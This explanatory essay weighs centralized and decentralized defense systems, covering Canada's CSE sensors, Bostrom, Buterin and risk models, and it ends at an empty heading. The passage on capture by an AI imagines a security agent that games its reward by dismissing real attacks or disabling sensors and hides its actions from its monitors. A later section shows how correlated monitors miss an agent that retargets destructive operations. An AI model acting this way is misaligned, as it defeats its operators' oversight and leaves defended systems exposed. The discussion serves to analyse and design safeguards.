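# Centralized defense systems as targets for attack and tools of control

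## What a centralized defense system is and how it can go wrong

In a centralized defense system, one body collects data, makes decisions or issues commands to protect many sites. Governments and companies build such systems to defend against cyberattacks, epidemics and infrastructure failures, often because a pattern that looks like noise at one site stands out when someone can compare many. But the operator needs access to all the sites to protect them, and anyone who gains control of the operator's equipment gains that access too.

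### One system in detail: Canada's government networks

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals-intelligence agency, has watched federal networks with its own sensors for more than fifteen years. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent watchdog, examined how the sensors worked between 2019 and 2021. According to NSIRA's *Communications Security Establishment’s Network-Based Solutions and Related CS/IA Activities*, a network sensor is a physical tap that copies everything entering or leaving a network and sends the copy to CSE. CSE can rebuild emails, browsing histories and files from the copied data. Shared Services Canada, the government's information-technology provider, ran the networks of about 90 departments and agencies in those years, so a single partnership with it gave CSE the inbound and outbound traffic of them all.

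A tap at the edge of a network misses much of what happens on the machines inside it, so CSE also places sensors on individual workstations and servers. In *Part III* of its 2021 special report on cyber defense, the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians counted 583,809 of these sensors in 2019–20, up from 161,012 four years earlier. CSE can use them to remotely inspect a machine and remove malicious software from it. Other sensors cover the government's cloud services.

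CSE's software also automatically blocks hostile addresses, web domains and known kinds of attack. It draws on all the sensors and on foreign intelligence, and when CSE identifies an attack on one department, it programs the other departments' defenses to block it too. In 2010, almost as soon as CSE put its sensors on a network shared by dozens of federal bodies, it discovered Chinese state-sponsored intruders in the Treasury Board Secretariat and the Department of Finance. By March 2026, its sensors also ran on government systems in all three territories and several provinces, according to CSE's *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026*.

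Such an operation is usually called a security operations center, meaning the team and tools that watch an organization's networks and respond to attacks. Many companies run their own, and CSE runs one for almost the whole federal government.

### Collecting, deciding and commanding

Calling a system "central" leaves out most of what a designer needs to know. Defending a site involves collecting data, deciding what counts as a threat, and commanding a response, and each can be done centrally or by the sites themselves. Canada alone has several of these combinations.

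| Arrangement in Canada | Who collects | Who decides | Who commands the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network sensors with automatic blocking | CSE | CSE | CSE |
| Threat warnings to subscribers | CSE and its partners | CSE | Each subscriber |
| Blocks that Shared Services Canada requests | CSE and Shared Services Canada | Shared Services Canada | CSE |
| The 2014 order to disconnect vulnerable servers | Each department checks its own servers | Chief Information Officer | Chief Information Officer |

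The warnings come from the National Cyber Threat Notification System, through which CSE sent more than 97,000 alerts in 2025–26. The 1,363 subscribing organizations decide for themselves whether to act on them. The April 2014 order followed the public disclosure of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. The government's Chief Information Officer told every department to take vulnerable servers offline until it had repaired them. Nobody had to read a department's traffic to give that order, because the flaw was already public.

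The split matters because an attacker would gain a different power from capturing each function. Someone who took over the notification service could learn which subscribers had weak spots and send false warnings, but could not disconnect anyone. Control of collection alone would allow spying on every connected site. Control of the deciding function is a less obvious danger and possibly a worse one, because an intruder who can edit the list of threats can remove his own tools from it, or add a legitimate service so that the system automatically blocks it.

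How centralized command is also depends on whether a site can refuse an order. Shared Services Canada once shut down a department's weak login system, which required only one proof of identity, but department officials had the decision reversed. Three months later a foreign state broke in, and the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians judged the reversal a key factor. The same power to refuse could protect a department from a wrongful command.

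With the three functions in hand, the main terms are easy to fix:

- A **centralized** design is one in which a single body collects, decides or commands for many sites. It is worth saying which.
- In a **federated** design the data stay with local holders, who share only counts, alerts or model updates (the adjustments that each holder makes to a common statistical model after training it on local data). A center may still combine what the holders share. If it also declares the threat or orders the response, the design remains centralized in that function.
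- In a **decentralized** design each site collects, decides and responds for itself. Sites may trade warnings, but no body acts for the rest.

The same test works outside computing. Biosurveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of health or environmental data, such as laboratory results, emergency-room visits or sewage samples, to detect outbreaks. A health ministry could pool every patient record in one database, or hospitals could keep the records and send the ministry daily counts. Either way, the ministry might decide when to declare an outbreak, while either the ministry or the town might order a school to close.

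Spreading a system over more machines does not by itself decentralize it. *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2023) distinguishes a function that depends on one machine or cable from a function that one party controls. Engineers can reduce dependence on one machine by duplicating it, but the same party can still control every copy. Large cloud companies, for example, keep plenty of spare equipment but generally run it on one body of code and through one control plane, the software that issues commands to all the machines. A system that begins with many operators may also lose them over time. Anyone may run an email server, but fighting spam takes so much work that many people leave it to a specialist provider, and the market has concentrated.

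### Four failures

**Accidental outage.** A defense system can cause harm without anyone intending it. A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops or subverts the whole system. In a common-cause failure, separate parts fail at the same time because they share a component, supplier or setting, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. Smaller faults, such as automatically blocking the wrong traffic, are harder to notice. Shared Services Canada told NSIRA that it sometimes could not quickly find the cause of an apparent block or other odd behavior on its own network.

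**Capture by an intruder.** A defense system is captured when someone or something not entitled to control it gains control, whether a foreign hacker or an insider who exceeds his authority. An attack on Canada's National Research Council in 2014 gives some idea of the harm that could follow, although it captured no defense system and CSE's sensors did not then cover the council's network. Chinese state-sponsored intruders sent deceptive emails to the council's accounts, stole more than 40,000 files and then used the council's network to get into other government organizations. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians put the cost of dealing with the attack at over $100 million. A defense center that copies the traffic of 90 bodies and can delete software on hundreds of thousands of machines would presumably be worth far more to the same intruders than one research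 body with ordinary links to its neighbors.

**Capture by an AI that operates the system.** CSE's automatic blocking already uses machine learning, for example to recognize computer-generated domain names. In this narrow use, a program classifies and a preset rule determines the response. An AI agent, which is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with limited human direction, has much more latitude. Given a goal in ordinary language, it picks a step, takes it, checks the result and picks another. In a security operations center, an agent might read an alert, pull the login records, conclude that someone has stolen an employee's password and disable the account. To do this, it needs much the same access as a human analyst.

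A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers train modern AI systems by strengthening whatever behavior scores well on some measure, instead of writing the goals in directly, and the measure is only a stand-in for what they want. Suppose they reward a security agent for the number of alerts it resolves. The agent can raise its score by investigating alerts, but also by marking real attacks as false alarms or switching off a sensor that keeps producing alerts. An agent that learned to do this might look very efficient. A more serious possibility is an agent with a goal that human correction would interfere with. Such an agent would have a reason to hide its actions from the people who monitor it, and in a defense center it might be running the monitoring systems. The logs would show only valid passwords, because no one would have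 broken in. People disagree about how likely this is. What such an agent could do depends on the access its operators have granted, which a designer can decide in advance. In March 2026 CSE published guidance that calls for continuous monitoring of AI systems and human oversight of critical decisions.

**Misuse by the lawful owner.** Misuse occurs when the owner of a defense system uses it for a purpose that its mandate does not allow or that the public would reject. It can begin without bad intentions, through mission creep, which is the gradual extension of a system beyond its approved purpose.

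A borderline case comes from Canada, where the Minister of National Defence authorizes CSE's collection on federal networks and an independent official, the Intelligence Commissioner, must approve the authorization. In June 2022 the commissioner declined to approve one part of it, which concerned information from outside suppliers that might intrude on Canadians' privacy. CSE kept acquiring the information. It argued that the law required no authorization, because taking data from a supplier did not count as acquiring it from the global information infrastructure, the statute's term for the Internet and other communications systems. NSIRA called CSE's decision concerning and its legal argument tenuous. It also traced the problem to a mismatch between two sections of the act and recommended changing the law so that the minister could authorize such collection. CSE had raised the matter in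 its own application and wanted the data for cyber defense, so it was hardly hijacking the system for another purpose. But it relied on its own reading of the law to continue the collection after an overseer had refused approval, and an owner with worse purposes could do the same.

### Why a safeguard against one failure may not help with another

Secrecy is the clearest example. Attackers who know what a sensor looks for can avoid it, so operators have good reason to tell outsiders little. In Canada, those outsiders included Shared Services Canada, which owned the network. It told NSIRA that CSE's sensors were "black boxes" and that it had received no explanation of the processes, tools or risks, although a 2014 agreement obliged CSE to provide one. It therefore could not properly inform the 90 or so bodies it served, while CSE was assuring the minister that it deployed sensors only with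 the system owner's informed consent. Shared Services Canada also said, however, that it had a solid understanding of CSE's role and trusted its work. The minister was not clearly informed either. Taps on federal networks are certain to pick up private information about Canadians, because Canadians write to their government, yet from 2020 CSE's applications to the minister described this as something that "may" happen. This secrecy doesn't help attackers, but it meant that the people with the standing to object to misuse knew less than they should have. Shared Services Canada also had trouble tracing faults on its network, which suggests that secrecy makes accidents harder to diagnose too.

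Outside approval, by contrast, can restrain an owner who respects the law, for example by requiring both a minister and a commissioner to agree. It does not restrain an intruder or a misaligned AI, since neither would seek approval. Approval also takes time. When CSE detected a state's attack on a Canadian company in 2019, it needed the minister's authorization before it could deploy its sensors there. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians warned that an advanced attacker can do serious damage in a worryingly short period.

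Spare equipment protects against breakdowns, but if every spare obeys the same control plane, an intruder who takes over the control plane gets the spares along with everything else. Passwords and background checks keep strangers out, but they don't stop the owner, who is entitled to access, or an AI agent using credentials its operators have issued. Requiring a person to confirm each drastic command would do more against a misaligned agent, though it would slow the system down somewhat. It would do little against an owner whose staff follow orders, or against an intruder who has stolen the confirming person's account.

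### Three counts for comparing designs

Since no safeguard covers every failure, the choice between a centralized and a decentralized design depends on three things. The first is **resistance to capture**, or how hard it is for an intruder, an insider or an AI to gain control, and how much they would then control. The second is **resistance to misuse by the state**, which depends on what the owner can technically do, who would notice misuse, and whether anyone could stop it. The third is **threats detected**, meaning the attacks, outbreaks or faults that one design would catch and the other would miss.

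Decentralizing a defense system does not automatically make it safer from attack or from misuse as a tool of control. Nottingham observes that decentralized systems may have more vulnerabilities in total and may respond less well to problems that affect all their parts, and that a central institution gives the public one place to focus its limited attention. If ninety departments each had their own private monitoring arrangement, it would be harder for anyone to take control of them all, but the arrangements would also be harder to inspect.

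Advocates of a centralized system base their case on detection, but whether a given threat requires such a system is disputed. The Canadian evidence is favorable but thin. According to the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians' *Part V*, which assesses the whole framework, Canada has blocked or limited attacks of kinds that succeeded in other states, whereas less than a decade earlier several damaging attacks had reached core institutions. Canada's defenses changed in many ways over those years, so the improvement cannot all be credited to central monitoring. NSIRA saw cases in which sensor data helped stop an attack, but it did not set out to assess effectiveness. CSE's own figures show 1.6 billion blocks of malicious traffic a day in 2018–19 and 1.3 billion a day in 2019–20, a year in which the number of sensors on individual machines rose by 44 percent. These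 totals depend on the volume of hostile traffic as well as the quality of the defense, and they do not show how much of that traffic the departments' own firewalls would have stopped.

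## Deciding whether a threat needs a central defense

Some threats get in through the least protected site, while a single capable defender can deal with other threats for everyone. Economists use this difference to predict when people left to themselves will protect one another badly. The difference also helps a designer decide whether a defense needs a center and, if so, whether the center must collect data, decide what counts as a threat, or command the response.

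In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Hal Varian applied the idea to computer systems, using three cases from his fellow economist Jack Hirshleifer. He illustrates them with a city protected by walls. In the **total effort** case, there is one wall, and its strength depends on the builders' combined work. In the **weakest link** case, the wall varies in height, and attackers can climb over at the lowest point. In the **best shot** case, there are several walls, and only the highest matters. Everyone in the city is protected whether or not they helped build the walls, so each resident has a reason to free-ride, or leave the work to others.

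### What each kind of protection asks of a center

Collecting samples is close to a pure case of total effort. Suppose ten towns test their sewage for a new virus, and the chance of catching it early depends on how many samples they take between them. Suppose also that early warning is worth $10 million to each town, a unit of sampling costs $1 million, and x units give a 1 − e^(−x) chance of success, so each extra unit helps less than the last. A town acting alone would buy 2.3 units, for a 90 percent chance, because any more would cost it more than it gained. The other nine would then buy nothing. But early warning is worth $100 million to the ten together, so they should buy 4.6 units, for a 99 percent chance. Varian proves that under total effort, people acting separately always do too little. The work also falls to whoever has the most to gain relative to his costs, who may not be the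 person who could do it most cheaply.

A center can fix this by paying for the samples. It has less need to hold them, since the towns can send it their counts to add up. It also doesn't need to give the towns orders.

Finding a software flaw is a best-shot problem. Once one researcher has found the flaw and published it, the other searches add nothing. Each researcher would therefore rather wait for someone else to find it, and people do seem to behave this way. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in turn and found the most free riding under best shot and the least under weakest link. So there is a good case for concentrating money and skill in one strong laboratory, or in a few because nobody knows beforehand who will find the flaw. The laboratory doesn't need access to the machines it protects,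 because it can publish what it finds.

Containing an outbreak is closest to the weakest-link case, because the disease can escape through whichever town does the least. If the ten towns are identical, each is willing to spend 2.3 units on containment as long as it expects the others to do the same, and this is also the best level for the group. The towns may need reassurance, but nobody has to force them. If one town values containment at only $2 million, however, it spends only 0.7 units. This limits all ten towns to a 50 percent chance of containment, compared with 89 percent at the best level for the group.

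An outside body has most to offer here, but it need not take command. If the reluctant town matched the group's best level, it would lose about $0.7 million and each of the others would gain about $2.4 million, so the others could pay it to comply. A court could also set a standard of care and make anyone who fell short pay for a failure. Varian shows that this negligence rule gives each participant a reason to meet the standard if the others do, but that making someone pay for every failure regardless of fault generally doesn't work for weakest-link problems. Central command becomes more attractive when there is no time to bargain or sue, or when a town cannot or will not comply at any price.

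The number of participants also affects reliability when their costs vary. Adding more makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a newcomer may be very good at the job, but makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer may be very bad at it. A national system with thousands of sites therefore needs a common minimum standard more than a group of ten towns does.

Most real threats mix the three. Heartbleed had to be discovered only once for the whole world, but every department in Canada had to find and repair its own servers, and the Chief Information Officer's order dealt only with that work. It makes sense to apply the test to each task separately, because one task may need central command while another needs only a published warning.

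Varian also adds an attacker to the model and compares each side's cost of effort with what that side has at stake. If the defender's cost is lower relative to his stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If the attacker's is lower, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender must do everything he can. Merging ninety departments' defenses into one raises the stakes for both sides, and if they rise equally, the comparison doesn't change. But an intruder might also use a captured center against targets outside the ninety departments, which would raise only the attacker's stake.

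### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

The attacker in Varian's model gives up when the cost is too high. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries about people who would not. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, he imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and he regards that difficulty as luck.

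The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is the present one, and it has three features:

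- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do what almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

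Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this last group and that no threat of punishment would stop them. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. He guesses that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, since some inventions might need only one willing user. Restricting access to materials would fail if the materials were as common as glass.

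The remaining option is preventive policing good enough to stop anyone who starts preparing such an attack, and global governance that can make every state adopt it. In Varian's terms, this is an extreme weakest-link problem. One state that refused to police its population would leave all the others exposed, and within each state one unwatched person might be enough to carry out the attack.

Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious and can send the police or a drone. Data collection, decisions and command are all centralized. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output. It would take years to build, but a dangerous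 discovery might give only hours or days of warning, so he considers building it in advance and leaving most of its powers unused.

Only some of Bostrom's scenarios call for watching everyone, mainly those in which a few people could cause mass destruction with ordinary materials. If a new weapon rewarded whichever state struck first, closer surveillance of citizens would not remove the incentive to attack first, and Bostrom thinks it might make war worse by strengthening governments' hold on their populations. If millions of small polluters were ruining the climate, the authorities could penalize most of them afterward and let a few go unpunished.

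Bostrom warns that surveillance on this scale could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everybody and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, because an ideology or special interest that captured it might never permit an alternative. Even a surveillance system left on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever came to power next. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates and letting each official see only the information they legitimately need, but he doesn't claim that this would work in practice. He reaches no overall verdict on surveillance. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true either, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

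He also describes much narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. These measures would centralize control of one dangerous activity without restricting other activities, but they would protect only against threats that somebody had already thought of.

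### Buterin's case for defense without a center

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, would rather not build such a center at all. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, quotes his objection to plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed an alternative called d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It aims to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, and to choose the ones that do not give more power to a central authority.

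In his restatement, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin uses Bostrom's surveillance tag as an example of what he wants to avoid, and argues that the center is often the source of risk. He points to the World Health Organization, which for years did not acknowledge that Covid-19 was airborne. He also says that government-funded research may have caused the pandemic, though this remains unproven.

Buterin's most specific example is an imagined outbreak of a new virus in 2042. Sewage monitoring and public analysis of social media have stopped two earlier outbreaks. Ventilation and air filters slow this one before anybody changes their behavior, and people carry pocket testers that detect the virus in breath or room air. Any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from openly published instructions. Thousands of people share readings from their devices, and cryptography makes it hard to use the data for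 any other purpose. About 60 percent of people wear masks when the testers sound and stay home when infected, and the outbreak ends within two months.

If this worked, it would turn a weakest-link problem into something closer to a total-effort problem, since 40 percent of the population could ignore the advice without ruining the defense. But success depends heavily on how well the filters work. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If filtering cuts that to 1.5, and 60 percent of people reduce their own spread by two-thirds, the number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. If filtering cuts it only to 2.4, the same behavior leaves it at 1.44 and the outbreak grows. These figures are invented, and Buterin offers no measurements to show which case is more realistic. The defense would also be less decentralized than it looks if one company supplied the testers'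 software, because a bad update could make all their tests fail at once.

To protect computers, Buterin relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified, and on sandboxing, which confines a program so that a fault in it is less likely to spread. Both protect a machine without anyone watching its traffic. Against false information, he favors prediction markets and Community Notes, a system in which users of a social network add corrections to posts. All of this needs money, and he concedes that avoiding central control makes it harder to earn. This is another case of the free-rider problem, and he wants new ways for large groups to fund the work jointly.

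He makes some concessions on AI. The objection he found most persuasive was that AI far beyond human ability might arrive in about six years, before anyone could build all these defenses. His first answer is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe. Liability could strengthen weak links without a central operator, although Varian's result suggests that owners should pay only if they were careless.

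If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a means of cutting the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of the military. The bodies would have to authorize all the chips or none. This is a very narrow form of central command. Whoever captured one body could do great harm by halting all the chips, but could not read anyone's data or exempt a favored user. Buterin calls both liability and the chip controls stopgaps, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer now.

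### When cheap weapons favor the attacker

Some critics of d/acc expect weapons so cheap and destructive that no defense at the target could keep up. An undated forum essay, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, argues that advanced AI could help people make several such weapons. A defender has to prepare for all of them, because an attacker can pick whichever one the defender has neglected. The author argues that releasing two diseases at once is much cheaper than preparing for several. Even an excellent missile shield can't stop a bomb that arrives in a shipping container. Threats of retaliation may restrain a few states, but they become less dependable as more people acquire the weapons.

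On this view, handing out powerful AI for defense would also equip the people most likely to misuse it. The author concludes that a central authority must get the technology first and keep everyone else from building the weapons, and expects the United States and China to fill that role. The authority could still let others use restricted AI systems. The author thinks most people would probably be all right even under a handful of rulers, since a few generous ones could support everybody at little cost to themselves.

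A commenter replies that people also have an urge to dominate others, which in many is stronger than their generosity. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect its government from foreigners, while its citizens have nothing to threaten that government with. This warning about rulers is fair whether or not cheap weapons exist. The commenter also thinks small groups could harm the strongest powers but never defeat them, because germs act slowly and drones can stop other drones. This argument is weaker, because Bostrom's attackers, whose motives might be hatred, revenge, extortion or delusion, could destroy a city without defeating an army.

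The central defender's own AI is also a risk. The essay treats misaligned AI as a danger when other people build it, but mostly assumes that the authority's AI will obey. Having fewer developers does make it less likely that someone will build a misaligned system. If a hundred developers each had an independent 1 percent chance of building one, the chance that at least one of them did would be 63 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single developer. If one such system could destroy everyone, this would be a strong argument for having a single developer. But if the other ninety-nine developers could contain it, a single developer might be the greater danger, because nobody else would be strong enough to stop its AI, or to stop leaders who used an obedient AI to seize power.

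### What the arguments assume about offense and defense

Nobody can yet measure the balance of offense and defense for weapons that do not exist. Buterin's argument requires defense to win in every field where a single defeat would be irreparable, since secure software cannot stop a germ. Bostrom himself favors developing protective technologies first, but points out that this won't work permanently if destruction keeps its advantage no matter how far technology advances. The forum essay assumes that destruction will keep it. Nuclear missiles, which are very hard to intercept, give that assumption some support, but another of the essay's examples, mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules), is still hypothetical.

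Defending against a weapon may not require watching the whole population, even if the weapon favors the attacker. Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons, thanks partly to treaties, and that no private group is believed ever to have had one. Because nuclear material is scarce, inspectors have something specific to guard. His panopticon makes sense only if a weapon's ingredients are everywhere and preparing an attack takes long enough, and looks different enough from ordinary life, for the police to step in. The case for universal surveillance therefore assumes that attackers win once an attack has begun and that police can stop them while they are still preparing it, and either assumption could be false.

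Most attacks and outbreaks that existing systems face are far less extreme. A government can survive a stolen password or a local outbreak and improve its defenses afterward. For example, Bostrom's argument gives little support to copying all the traffic of ninety departments, because an intrusion into one of them would not devastate civilization. The case for copying it all has to rest on the attacks that central monitoring would catch and a less intrusive arrangement would miss.

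## Estimating what failure or capture of the center would cost

A center may catch attacks that separate systems would miss, but a designer has to weigh that gain against the damage if the center fails or is captured. A small worked example, with illustrative probabilities, helps show which facts determine whether the gain outweighs the damage.

### A hundred regional systems or one central system

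Suppose each of a country's hundred regions runs its own defense system, and each system has a 5 percent chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. A single system covering every region would have better staff and equipment, and only a 1 percent chance of failing. On average, the country would lose five regions a year with separate systems and one with the central system.

The averages do not show how differently the two systems' losses are spread across years. With separate systems, at least one region fails in 99.4 percent of years, but more than ten fail in only about 1 percent. With a central system, all regions fail together in 1 percent of years and none fail in the rest.

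A region in trouble can usually borrow engineers and equipment from its neighbors, unless they are in trouble too. Suppose, then, that harm grows with the square of the number of regions lost, so that losing two is four times as bad as losing one. For separate systems, the expected harm is the square of the average number of regions lost plus the variance, or 5² + (100 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 29.75. For the central system, it is 0.01 × 100² = 100. On average, the central system loses a fifth as many regions, but the expected harm is more than three times as great.

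Nobody knows whether harm grows with exactly the square. If it grew with the power of 1.5, the central system would still be slightly better, at 10 against about 12, and the ranking changes at a power of just under 1.6. The ranking also depends on how often the center fails. With squared harm, the central system is better only if it fails in fewer than 0.3 percent of years, and above 5 percent it is worse even on the plain average. A designer whose estimate falls between these two rates has to decide how much worse one nationwide failure is than a hundred local ones spread over many years.

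The example leaves out the attacks that only the center would detect. To make up its deficit of about 70 units of harm, the center would have to prevent the equivalent of one attack every year that would otherwise take out eight or nine regions at once.

Failure and capture also need separate estimates. If CSE's automatic blocking stopped working, Canadian departments would still have their own firewalls, but an intruder who captured CSE's systems could use CSE's access to attack those departments. A designer can run the same calculation for each case, with a larger harm for capture.

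### Why the center's failure rate depends on attackers

Unlike equipment failures, attacks are more likely where the reward is greater. Suppose an attempt on any system costs $10 million and succeeds one time in five, and that control of one region is worth $5 million to the attacker and control of the center $500 million. An attempt on a region would return $1 million on average, less than it costs, so nobody would make one. An attempt on the center would return $100 million on average. One attempt a year would raise the center's failure rate from 1 percent to about 21 percent, and it would then lose more regions on average than the separate systems do.

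The center can respond by spending more, since it has a hundred regions' budgets to spend on one set of defenses. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the attacker's costs rise. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026), models an attacker who faces many AI agents built on the same underlying model. If the prize grows in proportion to the number of agents and the cost of an attack stays the same, the worst losses also grow with the number of agents.

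That result doesn't depend on a central office. A hundred regional systems running identical software are almost as valuable a target, because an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them.

### When separate systems fail together

The figure of 29.75 applies only if the regional systems fail independently. Suppose instead that they all rely on one component, such as a server that sends out their updates, and that each year it has a 0.5 percent chance of taking every region down. Average losses rise only from 5 regions to about 5.5, but average squared harm rises from 29.75 to 79.6. The shared component accounts for 50 of that, which would remain even if the regions made their own systems perfect. If the component's annual failure rate passed 0.7 percent, the separate systems would do worse than the central one on both measures.

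Adding regions doesn't help either. Nagaraj and Lee prove this using expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. With the shared component, the average share of regions lost in the worst 1 percent of years never falls below about half, however many regions there are, because the component fails in half of those years. Without it, that share would shrink toward 5 percent as the number of regions grew.

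The organization chart is therefore a poor guide to how independent the systems are. For each supplier, update channel, password, clock and power supply, a designer has to ask how many regions would stop if it failed. CrowdStrike's faulty update hit otherwise unconnected companies, and the intruders who attacked about thirty Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025 found the same make of firewall at each.

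Links between systems can also let a single intrusion spread widely. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of contagion, an intrusion dies out if each captured system leads, on average, to the capture of fewer than one other. If the average is 1.5, a single intrusion can spread to about 58 percent of the systems. Dividing the network into ten isolated blocks would limit the spread to about 6 percent, but an attacker who could start in all ten blocks would again reach about 58 percent.

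### The software monoculture debate

The best-known argument about shared components is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), which argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a security risk. When nearly every desktop runs the same operating system, a worm that can get into one can get into nearly all of them. A passage quoted by the digital-rights network EDRi recommended avoiding monoculture in operating systems for the same reasons as in farming. The report also asked governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. Geer lost his job at the security company @stake, which said he had published without its approval.

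Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, accepted that the monoculture was a national and global risk but found the report "strangely unsatisfactory". He also quoted a reporter who called it the latest salvo against Microsoft by its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The association plainly had an interest, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. About two years later, Geer wrote in a follow-up, *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, that the idea was not original to the report and that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest had probably been the first to use the word "monoculture", in 1997.

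Microsoft responded by making copies of the same product differ. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports the company's announcement that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code to defend against viruses and worms. Each machine arranges its memory differently, so an attack written for one arrangement will usually crash on another. Geer felt vindicated but insisted that the risk remained. He had a point, because scrambling works against only one class of flaw. It doesn't protect against a bad update sent by the supplier or by an intruder who has taken control of the supplier.

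Using several suppliers does help with those, but it has a drawback. Suppose half the regions in the example switch to an unrelated component with the same 0.5 percent failure rate.

| Design | Average regions lost per year | Average squared harm | Chance of losing at least half the regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central system | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Separate systems, nothing shared | 5 | 29.75 | practically zero |
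| Separate systems, one shared component | 5.5 | 79.6 | 0.5% |
| Separate systems, two components, half the regions on each | 5.5 | 57.2 | 1% |

The second supplier cuts the squared harm by more than a quarter but doubles the chance of a very large failure, because either component can now cause one. This helps a country that could recover from losing fifty regions but not a hundred, and hurts one that would be ruined by losing fifty. A second supplier also gives a thief more chances to steal a secret that every region holds, since he needs to find only one weak supplier. The country must also repair two sets of flaws and pay for two kinds of expertise.

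### Fleets of identical AI monitors

An operator might try to make a center safer by adding more AI monitors to watch it. Nagaraj and Lee show how little this achieves if the monitors make the same mistakes. Suppose each monitor's reading contains an error with variance σ², and any two monitors' errors have correlation r. The average of N readings then has an error variance of

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

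If the correlation r between monitors' errors is 0.5, using five monitors reduces the variance to 60 percent of a single monitor's, and using a hundred reduces it to 50.5 percent, but adding more can never bring it below 50 percent. In the model, the number of checks needed to notice a problem is proportional to this variance, so any number of monitors would still need at least half as many checks as one. If the errors were independent, the variance would keep falling toward zero as the operator added monitors.

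Shared errors among monitors slow detection, and a shared gap in what they measure can prevent it. If every monitor counts an agent's destructive operations and none checks their targets, the agent can switch from test files to vital ones without changing the counts. Five monitors that read the same log are also little better than one, because an intruder who forges the log defeats all five.

Using different underlying models would reduce the shared errors, though perhaps not in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee show that systems with nothing else in common can still fail together if they defer to one another more under stress, though they call this a conjecture when applied to AI agents. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models mostly followed their own information and copied others less than human professionals had, but copied more when instructed to maximize profit.

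The paper is preliminary and describes estimating such quantities from real systems as an unsolved problem. The formula is ordinary statistics, but nobody has established how large r is for the monitors on sale.

Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that no amount of monitoring lowers the chance of an irreversible act, but this follows from their assumption that nothing a monitor does can affect whether the act occurs. A more modest conclusion is that an alarm can come too late. An operator can require approval before each drastic command is carried out.

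### Splitting approval among several holders

In a k-of-n scheme, n people or organizations each hold a credential, and a command takes effect only when at least k of them use theirs. Suppose there are five holders. An attacker has a 5 percent chance of compromising each one, and each has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable when needed. All of these events are independent.

| Approvals required | Chance that an attacker gets enough | Chance that too few holders are available |
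|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

With a single holder, both columns would be 5 percent, so 3-of-5 lowers both by a factor of about 40. Requiring all five practically rules out capture but blocks the command more than one time in five. That might be acceptable for an order to cut off a hundred hospitals, but not for an order to stop a fast-moving intrusion.

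These figures assume independence, as the regional ones did. If all five holders use the same security device, and a flaw in it gives an attacker a 0.5 percent chance of compromising them all, the risk of capture under 3-of-5 rises from 0.12 percent to about 0.62 percent. Five officials who answer to the same minister count as one holder when estimating the risk of misuse by the state.

### The key to the internet's root zone

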